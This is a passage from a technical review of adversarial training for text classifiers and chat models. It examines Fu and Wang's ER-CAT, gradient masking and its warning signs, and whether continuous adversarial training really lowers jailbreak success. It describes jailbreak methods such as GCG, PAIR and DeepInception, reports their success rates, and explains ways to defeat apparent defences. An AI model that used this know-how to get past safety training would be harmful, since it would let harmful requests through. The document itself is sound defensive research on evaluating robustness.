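| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.013 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.168 | 1.26 |

When ε grows, the attacker moves the prediction less, as the theory implies, and the bound falls. But the actual risk under attack rises thirteenfold, because the added error in the network's own predictions outweighs the gain in stability. In this example, shrinkage lowers the risk only if ρM/N exceeds about 1.25, and at that point the risk is lowest when the network ignores the examples.

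One coordinate is an unfavourable case for the theory. With many coordinates, the attacker can align every change with the query, which makes the attack much stronger relative to the answer. For 100 independent coordinates of variance 1, with a fifth of the examples changed, some shrinkage lowers the risk once ρ exceeds roughly 0.5, a twentieth of the length of a typical input. Above about 0.8, ignoring the examples is again best. So the true risk can fall as ε rises in this model, but only for some attacks, and the theorem does not prove this.

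The surrogate loss raises a similar difficulty. For one coordinate, the exact training loss is lowest at a multiplier of 1, meaning no shrinkage, for any ε below about 1.25w. At ε = 0.5 and w = 1, the exact loss is 0.08 without shrinkage and 0.13 with the multiplier of 0.8. The ridge penalty in this example thus comes from the inequality that Fu and Wang used to make the problem solvable, and training on the true worst case would not shrink the prediction.

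The result also depends heavily on linearity. The trained network's prediction is linear in each example's embedding, so if its response is smaller near the training inputs, it is smaller by the same factor at any distance. This is how training on changes within ε can affect the response to much larger ones. The same isn't guaranteed in a deep network. Fu and Wang cite experiments from *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need* (Ahn and colleagues, 2024) in which linear attention shared properties with ordinary attention. Whether a chat model's sensitivity falls evenly at all distances would need to be tested separately.

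### Embeddings that outgrow the perturbation

The bound falls with ε only if the singular values do not grow in proportion. Doubling ε and every σᵢ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 16, which leaves the bound unchanged. Training favors this growth because the scale loophole exists here too. Multiplying W by a number c and K by 1/c² does not change the product WᵀKW, so every prediction stays the same. But KW becomes 1/c times as large, and the penalty in the surrogate loss, which depends on the square of KW, falls to 1/c² of its earlier value. With c = 10, the penalty drops by 99%, although the network responds to changed inputs exactly as before.

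This derivation is not in Fu and Wang's paper. Their proof finds the best attention weights, v and K, for a given embedding matrix. It treats the rest of the loss as constant, although the rest contains W, which is also trainable. In the one-coordinate example, the lowest surrogate loss for a given w is 2ε²/(w² + ε²). At ε = 1, this loss is 1 for w = 1 and 0.02 for w = 10, so training keeps increasing w. At w = 10 the multiplier is 0.99, so almost no shrinkage remains.

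Normalising the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, would prevent this, and they probably grew little in Fu and Wang's short training runs. Still, the theory lacks a necessary assumption that the embeddings are fixed or bounded.

### ER-CAT on six chat models

From the bound, Fu and Wang infer that an embedding matrix should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. The numerator contains the fourth powers of all of them, and the denominator contains the smallest. ER-CAT, or embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training, therefore adds a penalty for unevenness to the CAT loss,

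β Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the mean singular value and β the strength of the penalty. It took 100 to 200 seconds longer per model than CAT alone.

They trained six chat models with both methods and attacked each with 100 harmful requests, sampling five answers per attack prompt. Four of the six attacks add a 20-token suffix. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed role-play story. The table gives, as percentages, GCG's success rate, the average success rate over all six attacks, and the win rate, which is the judge model's length-adjusted measure of usefulness on ordinary requests.

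| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Six attacks, CAT | Six attacks, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
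| Gemma-2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Llama-2 is the clearest success. All six attacks worked less often, with PAIR's success rate falling from 13.4% to 4.6%, and the model lost less than two points of win rate. On Vicuna, all six attacks worked more often, with PAIR's success rate rising from 7.8% to 16.0%, but the model kept far more of its usefulness. Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of win rate and gained almost nothing. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, which is fair for Llama-2 and arguable for Vicuna and Mistral. Averaged over the attacks, though, ER-CAT made only two of the six models harder to break.

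Even where ER-CAT did better, the penalty may not be the reason, because Fu and Wang also changed α, a weight in the CAT loss, from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. A run with α = 0.1 and no penalty would separate the two effects, but the lowest β they report is 0.2.

Varying the penalty's strength, β, from 0.2 to 1 made no consistent difference. As β rose, GCG's success rate against Vicuna was 13.8%, 12.0%, 16.4%, 30.0%, 17.0% and 16.2%, and against Qwen2.5 it stayed between 14% and 19%. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser, AdamW, is responsible. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so if the penalty supplies most of the gradient for the embedding matrix, multiplying the penalty by five hardly changes the steps. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the missing run without the penalty more important. Two runs with similar settings may also differ by more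 than ER-CAT and CAT do on any model in the table, since the success rate against Vicuna jumped to 30% at β = 0.6.

As intended, the penalty lowered the matrix's largest singular values and raised the smallest compared with CAT, although Fu and Wang say the spread may not have narrowed enough.

None of this tests the theorem's central prediction, which is about the radius ε, because all of the runs above used a radius of 0.05. Fu and Wang also trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 at seven radii from 0 to 0.1. These runs, which they call preliminary, come much closer to a test, but Fu and Wang use them to compare the two methods. On Vicuna, the two methods stayed about equally robust as the radius rose. On Qwen2.5, CAT was very sensitive to the radius, and ER-CAT was more robust in most cases above 0.02. Vicuna quickly became less useful under CAT as the radius rose, which fits a theory in which a larger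 radius dulls the model's responses. But Fu and Wang do not claim that attack success falls steadily as ε rises with the thresholds and training data unchanged, which is the result that would support the theory's account of the protection.

### Related theories of in-context robustness

The earlier theory by Fu, Ding and colleagues has matched experiments better, but it explains a different kind of training, in which the network trains on the suffix attack itself. The network trains with M_train perturbed examples and is then attacked with M_test of them. The bound on its risk depends on √M_test / M_train, so training on 20 gives the same ratio against an attack of 100 as training on 40 gives against an attack of 400. Fu, Ding and colleagues also trained open chat models on adversarial suffixes, attacked them with suffixes of various lengths, and found that attack success rose with this ratio.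 This lends some credibility to using linear regression to study jailbreak suffixes, but not to the step from embedding perturbations to suffixes, which is new in Fu and Wang's version.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues studied attacks that force a model to give a chosen output. Their results give less support for using a linear network as a stand-in for a larger transformer. Linear transformers and transformers built like GPT-2 were both vulnerable, and adversarial training made them considerably more robust, even against stronger attacks than those used in training. However, attacks designed against ordinary least squares or a single step of gradient descent transferred poorly to transformers, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that transformers may learn linear regression by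 a qualitatively different method from these classical algorithms. The closed-form network takes a single, rescaled step of gradient descent from a guess of zero, so its weak points may differ from those of a larger transformer.

Moreover, in Fu and Wang's own formula, shrinkage only increases the size of the change such an attack needs. One changed example can still push the prediction to any value if the change is large enough, and a multiplier of 0.5 means the attacker must double the change. The theorem rules this out by limiting ρ.

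Two further papers study classification. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, showed that adversarial training can enable a single-layer linear transformer to classify robustly on unseen tasks, given only examples in the prompt. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) extended the analysis to several layers for data that form Gaussian clusters. In that setting, adversarial pretraining achieves the best possible robust error, which ordinary pretraining does not reach even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, adversarial pretraining lowers accuracy under mild conditions, and robust prediction needs more examples in the prompt than ordinary prediction.

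These results concern the rate of wrong labels under attack, which uniform shrinkage cannot change. If the sign of a score decides the label, halving the score on every input changes no label, with or without an attack. To become more robust, such a classifier has to change the relative weight it gives to different directions in the input, as the ridge term does when the embedding is stronger in some directions than in others. Uniform shrinkage also has no effect on the output of a chat model that always chooses its most probable token, since halving all its raw scores does not change which token ranks first. Shrinkage can explain why jailbreaks fail only if training reduces the model's response to the attack more than its response to the underlying harmful request.

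## Gradient masking and how classifiers were tested for it

Smoothing, coverage and shrinkage would each remove successful attacks or move them further from the original text, whereas gradient masking would leave them all in place and protect the model only until someone used a better search method.

### How gradients become useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term gradient masking for defences that lack gradients useful for generating adversarial examples. Masking can arise by accident during training. The paper calls it obfuscated gradients when it results from the defence's design, and describes three types found among the image defences that its attacks broke.

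- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, which a tiny change in brightness usually leaves as it was.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness while the model is in use. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units on every run, so a single gradient describes only one of many possible networks.
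- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend uses a second network to clean up each image before classifying it, and a gradient that passes back through the whole procedure becomes unusable.

Each type of gradient masking requires a different attack. Against thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed but computed the gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding. A network with the encoding and adversarial training had appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This attack reduced it to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Averaging the gradient over ten random runs and fixing a numerical problem reduced accuracy with pruning to 0%. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

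Stochastic gradient masking also occurs in text classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tests a classifier that hides randomly chosen words and averages its prediction over k random choices. The classifier was most robust at k = 1 and became more vulnerable as k grew. With a single random choice, the score jumps from one query to the next, so an attacker cannot tell whether a word swap or the randomness changed it. Averaging removes the noise and much of the protection, so the paper attributes most of the robustness to obfuscation.

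Athalye and colleagues judged two of nine defences free of obfuscated gradients, and adversarial training with PGD was one of them. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, and its developers had already checked it for all the usual warning signs.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. In each, an attack with more information or freedom does no better than one with less.

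- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks. Taking more steps should never make a white-box attack weaker, so the longer attack has probably become stuck at a point where the loss is only locally high.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. An attacker with full access could ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so extra access can only seem to hurt if the gradients mislead.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail. Such an attacker could replace the whole input with an example of another class, so every failure is a failure of the search.
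- Random sampling finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none. A useful gradient should do better than 100,000 or so random guesses.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate. The larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one, and many more.

The list may not cover every case of masking. Saturated scores, described below, can also hide from some of these checks.

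### One-step training

Adversarial training can itself produce masking if the inner attack is too weak. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that training with a one-step attack can make the loss small in two ways. Either no perturbation within the radius does much harm, or the loss surface curves so sharply near each input that a single gradient step lands somewhere harmless.

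Suppose an input has one coordinate, the radius is 0.1 and the loss at the input is 0.10. To the right of the input, the loss dips slightly and then climbs to 3 at +0.1. To the left, it rises slightly and then drops to 0.02 at −0.1. The gradient at the input points left, so a one-step attack moves to −0.1, and the loss used in training is 0.02. PGD with small steps also goes left and stops at the top of the slight rise. An attacker who starts PGD from a random point has a good chance of landing on the right-hand slope and reaching the loss of 3.

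Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of surface in an image classifier that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a one-step attack. The table shows the percentage of images the classifier got wrong.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One gradient step computed on another network | 43.8 | 36.3 |
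| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The one-step attack raised the adversarially trained network's error by less than five percentage points, but perturbations computed on a different network raised it more. Starting an attack with a random step also raised the error more than starting with a step along the gradient at the image.

Adversarial training masked the network's gradients by making them worse predictors of the loss further from the input, even though they were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10). One-step and many-step attacks chose perturbations with an average cosine similarity to each other of 0.13 on the ordinary network and only 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, so the training had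 weakened the attack itself as well as making the network more resistant to the perturbations it produced.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called a sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with FGSM, a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the full radius, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. When the training attacks started from the unaltered image, the network reached 85.2% accuracy on clean images but 0.0% under a 50-step PGD attack. Starting each training attack from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%, but doubling the step size brought it back to 0.0%.

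The collapse can happen within a single pass over the training data. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) saw this happen to an 18-layer network around pass 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone who tested only with that attack would have concluded that the network's robustness had doubled.

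They traced the collapse to the loss function becoming less locally linear, which they measured by gradient alignment. This is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Alignment dropped sharply at the same moment as accuracy under PGD. Penalizing poor alignment prevented the collapse and made one-step training nearly as effective as training with ten PGD steps.

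Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter on average, since a linear prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the step to 7/255 for a radius of 8/255 and used no randomness, the network kept 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with random starts. Even with random starts, the problem still occurred at larger radii, and accuracy under PGD was 0% once the radius reached 10/255. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports the same limit for a newer method that adds noise to one-step attacks.

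The network does equally well against the one-step attack on new images, so the term "overfitting" can mislead. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the failure as overfitting to the weak attack, not to the training data, and reproduces it with a second one-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that before the collapse, a few of the attack's outputs lower the loss instead of raising it, as the step to −0.1 did in the example above. Suppressing these cases during training prevented the collapse.

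These demonstrations all use image classifiers, but the same failure could occur in text, since several methods for language models use a single inner step. SMART probably avoids it because its radius is so small that the loss should be nearly linear within it. FreeLB takes several steps, and when Zhu and colleagues searched for the largest loss near each text, they got consistent results from different starting points, which is evidence against sharp curvature. For text classifiers, the evidence suggests that masking comes from the classifiers' scores instead.

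### Saturated scores

Before a classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities, it can divide them by a number called the temperature, T, which is normally 1. With two labels and a score gap of m in favour of the correct one, the correct label has probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

and increasing m by a small amount reduces the loss at the rate

(1/T) · 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

At T = 1, a gap of 2 gives the correct label a probability of 88%, and the rate is 0.12. At T = 0.05, dividing by T raises the gap to 40. The wrong label's probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the rate to about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the gradient has practically vanished. Changing the temperature doesn't change any text's label, so any word change that fools the classifier at one temperature also fools it at the other.

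Suppose an attacker can flip the label by swapping three words, each of which narrows the gap by 0.8.

| Words swapped | Score gap | Wrong label's probability at T = 1 | Wrong label's probability at T = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.9997 |

At T = 1, each swap brings the attacker visibly closer to success. At T = 0.05, the correct label's probability is so close to 1 before and after the first swap that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 in both cases. TextFooler relies on that probability, so it cannot distinguish a useful first swap from a useless one.

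Embedding attacks are less affected. With two labels, temperature changes the gradient's length but not its direction. PGD divides the gradient by its length, so it fails only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

A very high temperature has a similar effect because it pushes every probability towards 50%, leaving only tiny differences for the attacker to compare. In both cases the model is badly miscalibrated, meaning its confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

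### Raina and colleagues' experiments

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether this happens in practice. Its main experiments use DeBERTa, a language model about the same size as BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers attacked the model with TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, which replace words, and with DeepWordBug, which changes characters within words.

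Lowering the temperature of a model with ordinary training raised its accuracy from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, without changing the label it gave to any given text. Miscalibration alone can therefore produce a large apparent gain in robustness. Raising the temperature until the model's average confidence was 50.00007% had much less effect, giving accuracies of 21.0% under TextFooler and 32.2% under DeepWordBug.

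An attacker can undo the effect by recalibrating the model, which means choosing the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on a set of labelled texts. The attacker then searches for word changes using the recalibrated probabilities, and the experimenter tests the altered texts on the original model. The attacker needs the raw scores, because changing the temperature cannot restore differences between probabilities that have already rounded to 1.

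Raina and colleagues came across accidental overconfidence while studying DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training designed for images, which they adapted to perturb embeddings. The resulting model's average confidence was 99.97% on ordinary texts and 99.91% on texts that PWWS had altered, compared with 97.1% and 86.0% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which divides the gradient for the weights by its length before each update. PGD also divides a gradient by its length, but that gradient is for the perturbation. Without gradient normalisation, DDi-AT's confidence on ordinary texts was 97.0%, and with gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, it was 97.2%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial perturbation, raised confidence to 99.96%.

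They do not explain why normalisation has this effect. I suspect it gives too much influence to texts the model already labels correctly. These texts normally have short gradients, so they hardly change the weights. Once every gradient has the same length, a batch of easy texts changes the weights as much as a batch of hard ones, and the simplest way to lower the loss on easy texts is to make the scores larger.

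The table shows percentage accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes before and after recalibration. Accuracy on unaltered texts was between 87.9% and 89.0% in every row.

| Training | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 31.4 → 31.4 | 17.8 → 17.8 | 20.4 → 20.5 | 20.1 → 20.1 |
| Ordinary, normalised | 33.7 → 32.4 | 47.2 → 18.8 | 53.0 → 21.4 | 59.1 → 21.1 |
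| DDi-AT (normalised) | 39.2 → 31.8 | 56.5 → 18.4 | 61.1 → 23.1 | 66.7 → 22.9 |
| PGD, normalised | 39.9 → 33.7 | 58.0 → 17.7 | 64.5 → 25.2 | 67.0 → 25.7 |
| PGD | 33.7 → 33.7 | 19.9 → 19.9 | 26.7 → 26.7 | 26.1 → 26.1 |
| FreeLB | 32.5 → not clear | 19.5 → 19.5 | 24.6 → 24.4 | 24.5 → 24.5 |

(The published figure for FreeLB under BAE after recalibration repeats its accuracy on unaltered texts, and is presumably a misprint.)

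PGD training with normalisation appeared to triple accuracy under TextFooler. Recalibration removed the gain, leaving accuracy at 17.7%, about a point below ordinary training with normalisation. But the PGD model still led by 3.8 points under PWWS and 4.6 under DeepWordBug. Results varied by one or two points between training runs, so these leads are probably real, but they are much smaller than the first measurement suggested.

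Recalibration barely changed the results for PGD and FreeLB without normalisation, so their gains on this dataset are not due to miscalibration. The gains are small, at about 2 points under TextFooler and 4 to 6 under PWWS and DeepWordBug. One reason may be that the perturbations probably stayed far below the permitted length of 1, since training used five inner steps with a step size of 0.03.

Raina and colleagues also applied normalisation to ASCC, the method that perturbs embeddings within the region spanned by a word's synonyms. With normalisation, ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 54.3% but fell to 15.1% after recalibration. All the recalibrated figures are identical to those for ASCC without normalisation, so they may not be a separate measurement.

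### How overconfidence disrupts the attacks

TextFooler and PWWS both first rank the words in a text by their influence on the model's output. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings from the ordinary DeBERTa model with those from the same model at a lower temperature. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means identical rankings. The attacks therefore started from quite different words, even though the two versions label every text identically and so have the same weaknesses.

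Some attacks rank words by how much removing each one lowers the model's confidence. With two labels and exact arithmetic, temperature should not change this ranking, because confidence always falls as the gap between the two labels' logits narrows. Most of the scrambling in the ranking therefore probably comes from rounding, which makes many words appear to have no influence.

Some recalibration methods don't restore the signal. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a text that fools the recalibrated model also fools the original. Raina and colleagues tried Platt scaling as an alternative, but it was unstable. On the model with a raised temperature, it increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 70.3%, which made the illusion of robustness worse. That model also resisted ordinary recalibration, after which its accuracy under DeepWordBug was still 31.5%. When they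 instead searched for the temperature at which the attack worked best, accuracy fell to 22.0%.

### Other models, datasets and training settings

Lowering the temperature also raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa and from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT, so the illusion is not specific to DeBERTa.

The gains from PGD without normalisation vary much more between datasets. On AG News, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9% and under PWWS from 42.3% to 59.6%, and FreeLB did nearly as well. On Twitter messages labelled with one of six emotions, PGD made the model slightly less robust against all four attacks. Raina and colleagues do not report recalibrated results for these runs. Since PGD without normalisation did not produce unusual confidence on Rotten Tomatoes, I expect most of the gain on AG News to survive recalibration, though nobody has shown this.

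A stronger inner attack also reduced the illusion of robustness. Recalibration lowered DDi-AT's accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 23.1% with three inner steps, from 55.5% to 31.1% with five, and from 40.1% to 31.2% with seven. Results with more steps varied widely between runs, but the trend resembles the one in image classifiers, where a weak inner attack also produces false robustness. The cause is different, though, because here normalisation makes the model overconfident and curvature need not be involved.

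Raina and colleagues also tried training at a high temperature, which makes the scores spread further apart to compensate. Ordinary training with normalisation at T = 200 gave recalibrated accuracies of 26.8% under TextFooler, 31.5% under PWWS and 35.2% under DeepWordBug. These are higher than any of the recalibrated PGD results in the table, and adding PGD did not improve them further. On AG News, however, raising the training temperature to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

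They suggest that the wider gap between scores makes the label harder to flip. A wider gap can't be enough by itself, because multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen it without protecting any text. The training must also have widened the gap relative to how much a word swap changes the scores. Like the flooding result, this one shows that a text classifier can become more robust without adversarial perturbations.

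### Telling masking from smoothing

Small gradients can mean that the loss rises slowly throughout the neighbourhood, as the slope and curvature expansion describes, or only that the gradients no longer help the attacker find perturbations that raise the loss. The table gives the expected results of four tests for a smooth loss surface and for each kind of masking.

| Test | Smooth loss surface | Sharp curvature near the input | Saturated scores |
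| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibrate the temperature | Little change | Little change | Attacks succeed much more often |
| Transfer attacks from another model | Weaker than direct attacks | Can beat direct attacks | Can beat direct attacks |
| Search without gradients or scores | Finds little that direct attacks missed | Finds more | Finds more |
| Enlarge the radius | Success rises towards 100% | Success may stall | Success may stall |

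Recalibration requires little computation and is the most direct test for saturation, but it cannot detect sharp curvature, because changing the temperature does not remove the curvature. Gradient alignment can detect sharp curvature but not saturation. With two labels, temperature does not affect the direction of any gradient, so a saturated model can have perfect alignment and TextFooler can still fail against it.

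Transfer attacks don't use the target model's gradients or scores. Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that had fooled the ordinary model.

| Attack | Direct attack | Transfer from ordinary model | Direct attack after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 39.2 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| TextFooler | 56.5 | 52.5 | 18.4 |
| PWWS | 61.1 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 66.7 | 48.5 | 22.9 |

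For three of the four attacks, the transferred texts reduced accuracy more than the direct attack did, which is one of the warning signs. But under TextFooler, transfer exposed only 4 of the 38 points of accuracy that recalibration removed, and under BAE it revealed no problem. Word-substitution attacks usually stop as soon as the source model changes its label, so their texts lie just across that model's decision boundary and may not cross another model's. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

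For image classifiers, the standard evaluation already includes a search that doesn't use gradients. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* describes AutoAttack, which combines multi-step PGD with random search, as the accepted way to measure robustness reliably. A random search that relies on scores can still fail on a saturated model, so for text it is safer to use only the predicted labels. Short texts can be searched exhaustively. A sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes for each has 19,200 versions with one or two words changed, few enough to run through a classifier of BERT's size. Counting the sentences with at least one successful version would give the true accuracy under that attack, regardless of the model's gradients or confidence.

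Enlarging the radius is informative mainly when the attack does not succeed more often as a result. If an attack may change every word and the classifier still appears robust, the attack must be missing adversarial examples that exist. If success does rise, masking could still be keeping the attack from finding other examples at smaller distances. Large changes to a text can also change its correct label, so the experimenter has to check that the original label still applies.

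Li and colleagues' benchmark, which contains some of the largest reported gains for text classifiers, appeared three years before Raina and colleagues proposed recalibration as a test. Raina and colleagues used the benchmark's PGD and FreeLB settings, and the models they trained without normalisation were not saturated, at least on Rotten Tomatoes. Miscalibration is therefore unlikely to explain the benchmark's results for those two methods. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, the benchmark's strongest method against TextFooler on AG News. FreeLB++ had no such lead there against BERT-Attack, although both attacks rely on the model's scores and overconfidence should have hampered both. Recalibrating the FreeLB++ model and repeating the attacks would show how much of its lead is real.

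## Tests for masking in chat models

If masking alone explained CAT's robustness, gradient-based attacks should succeed less often after the training, while attacks that use neither gradients nor scores should succeed about as often as before.

### Six attacks sorted by what they use

Fu and Wang attacked six chat models before and after CAT. They divide their attacks into those that change tokens and those that rewrite the prompt, which doesn't separate out the ones that masking would hinder. Sorting them by the information they take from the model gives three groups:

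- Gradients and scores: GCG and Zhu's AutoDAN, which writes a readable suffix one token at a time.
- Scores only: BEAST, which extends several promising suffixes in parallel, and GCQ, which tries token changes after filtering them with a second model.
- Neither: PAIR, which reads only the model's answers, and DeepInception, which sends the same role-play story every time.

The table shows each attack's success rate before and after CAT, in per cent.

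| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | BEAST | GCQ | PAIR | DeepInception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 14.8 → 0.4 | 81.8 → 14.4 | 75.0 → 4.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 39.8 → 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 43.0 → 0.8 | 65.8 → 5.0 | 69.8 → 3.2 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 49.8 → 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 7.2 → 4.0 | 18.2 → 17.2 | 5.6 → 8.0 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 30.8 → 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 20.8 → 4.4 | 6.0 → 0.0 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 37.6 → 0.0 |
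| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 15.6 → 0.0 | 71.6 → 21.2 | 59.8 → 17.8 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 58.5 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 4.0 → 0.2 | 37.2 → 11.2 | 10.6 → 2.6 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 15.4 → 0.2 |
| Average | 54.1 → 14.3 | 15.0 → 0.9 | 49.2 → 12.2 | 37.8 → 6.0 | 42.3 → 9.7 | 38.7 → 2.5 |

Attack success rates fell in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The average drop was 78% for the two attacks that use gradients, 79% for the two that use only scores, and 85% for the two that use neither. If masking were the cause, we would expect the opposite order. The results for DeepInception are the hardest to explain by masking, because the attacker sends the same story before and after training and does no searching that masking could disrupt.

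Another test is to compare GCG, which uses gradients, with BEAST, which does not. Both add a suffix of 20 tokens, so they choose from roughly the same set of texts, although BEAST favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability. If CAT had made the gradients useless, GCG should have lost its lead over BEAST. It led by 54.1% to 49.2% before training and by 14.3% to 12.2% afterwards, so gradients helped about as much as before in relative terms. This comparison cannot detect saturated scores, because they would hinder both attacks.

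Llama-2 is the exception. GCG's success rate fell by 17 points but BEAST's by only one, which cut GCG's lead from 23 points to 6, and GCQ's success rate rose. With 100 requests, changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so GCQ's rise means little and BEAST's true success rate may have fallen by a few points. Still, partial masking would produce this pattern, and GCG's figure may overstate how much protection Llama-2 gained. Masking can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR's success rate fell by almost half and DeepInception's by three quarters.

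### PAIR against Phi-3 and Mistral

Xhonneux and colleagues' results look much more like masking. After CAT, GCG's success rate fell sharply on both Phi-3-Mini and Mistral, but PAIR worked as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral. The researchers also tried AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm guided by the model's scores. Its success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Phi-3-Mini and from 65% to 0% on Mistral.

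However, fixed texts also stopped working on these two models. The in-context attack with 64 compliant examples no longer succeeded on any request. Xhonneux and colleagues then reworded the harmful requests politely, without searching for effective wordings. After CAT training, the rate at which these polite requests obtained harmful answers fell from 25% to 10% for Phi-3-Mini, from 42.5% to 15% for Mistral, and from 52.5% to 0% for Zephyr. An attacker who sends a fixed text needs no guidance from the model, so masking could not have caused these reductions.

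PAIR can also fail against models trained on perturbed embeddings. Its success rate was 0% against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO instead of CAT. The CAPO model was weaker against the in-context attack, which succeeded on 17.5% of requests. The two losses evidently protect the same model against different kinds of text, which is hard to explain if both only hide the same weaknesses.

It is harder to explain why PAIR did so much better here than in Fu and Wang's experiments, where it succeeded on only 12.2% of requests to CAT-trained Mistral. The two groups used different versions of Mistral and different training settings. Fu and Wang's training also removed most of Mistral's usefulness, and a model that refuses more requests in general will also refuse more of PAIR's. They reimplemented all the attacks and averaged over five answers per prompt, so a prompt that works once in five tries counts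 as a fifth of a success. Their version of PAIR also succeeded less often against the original Mistral, at 56% compared with 90% here.

Reported success rates for PAIR can differ widely even on the same model. Against the public version of Zephyr trained with R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues report 60% in their table but 40% in their text. *MixAT*, by Dékány and colleagues (2025), reports 7.5% for the same model. Comparing trained and untrained models within one paper is therefore much more reliable than comparing results across papers.

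### What MixAT adds
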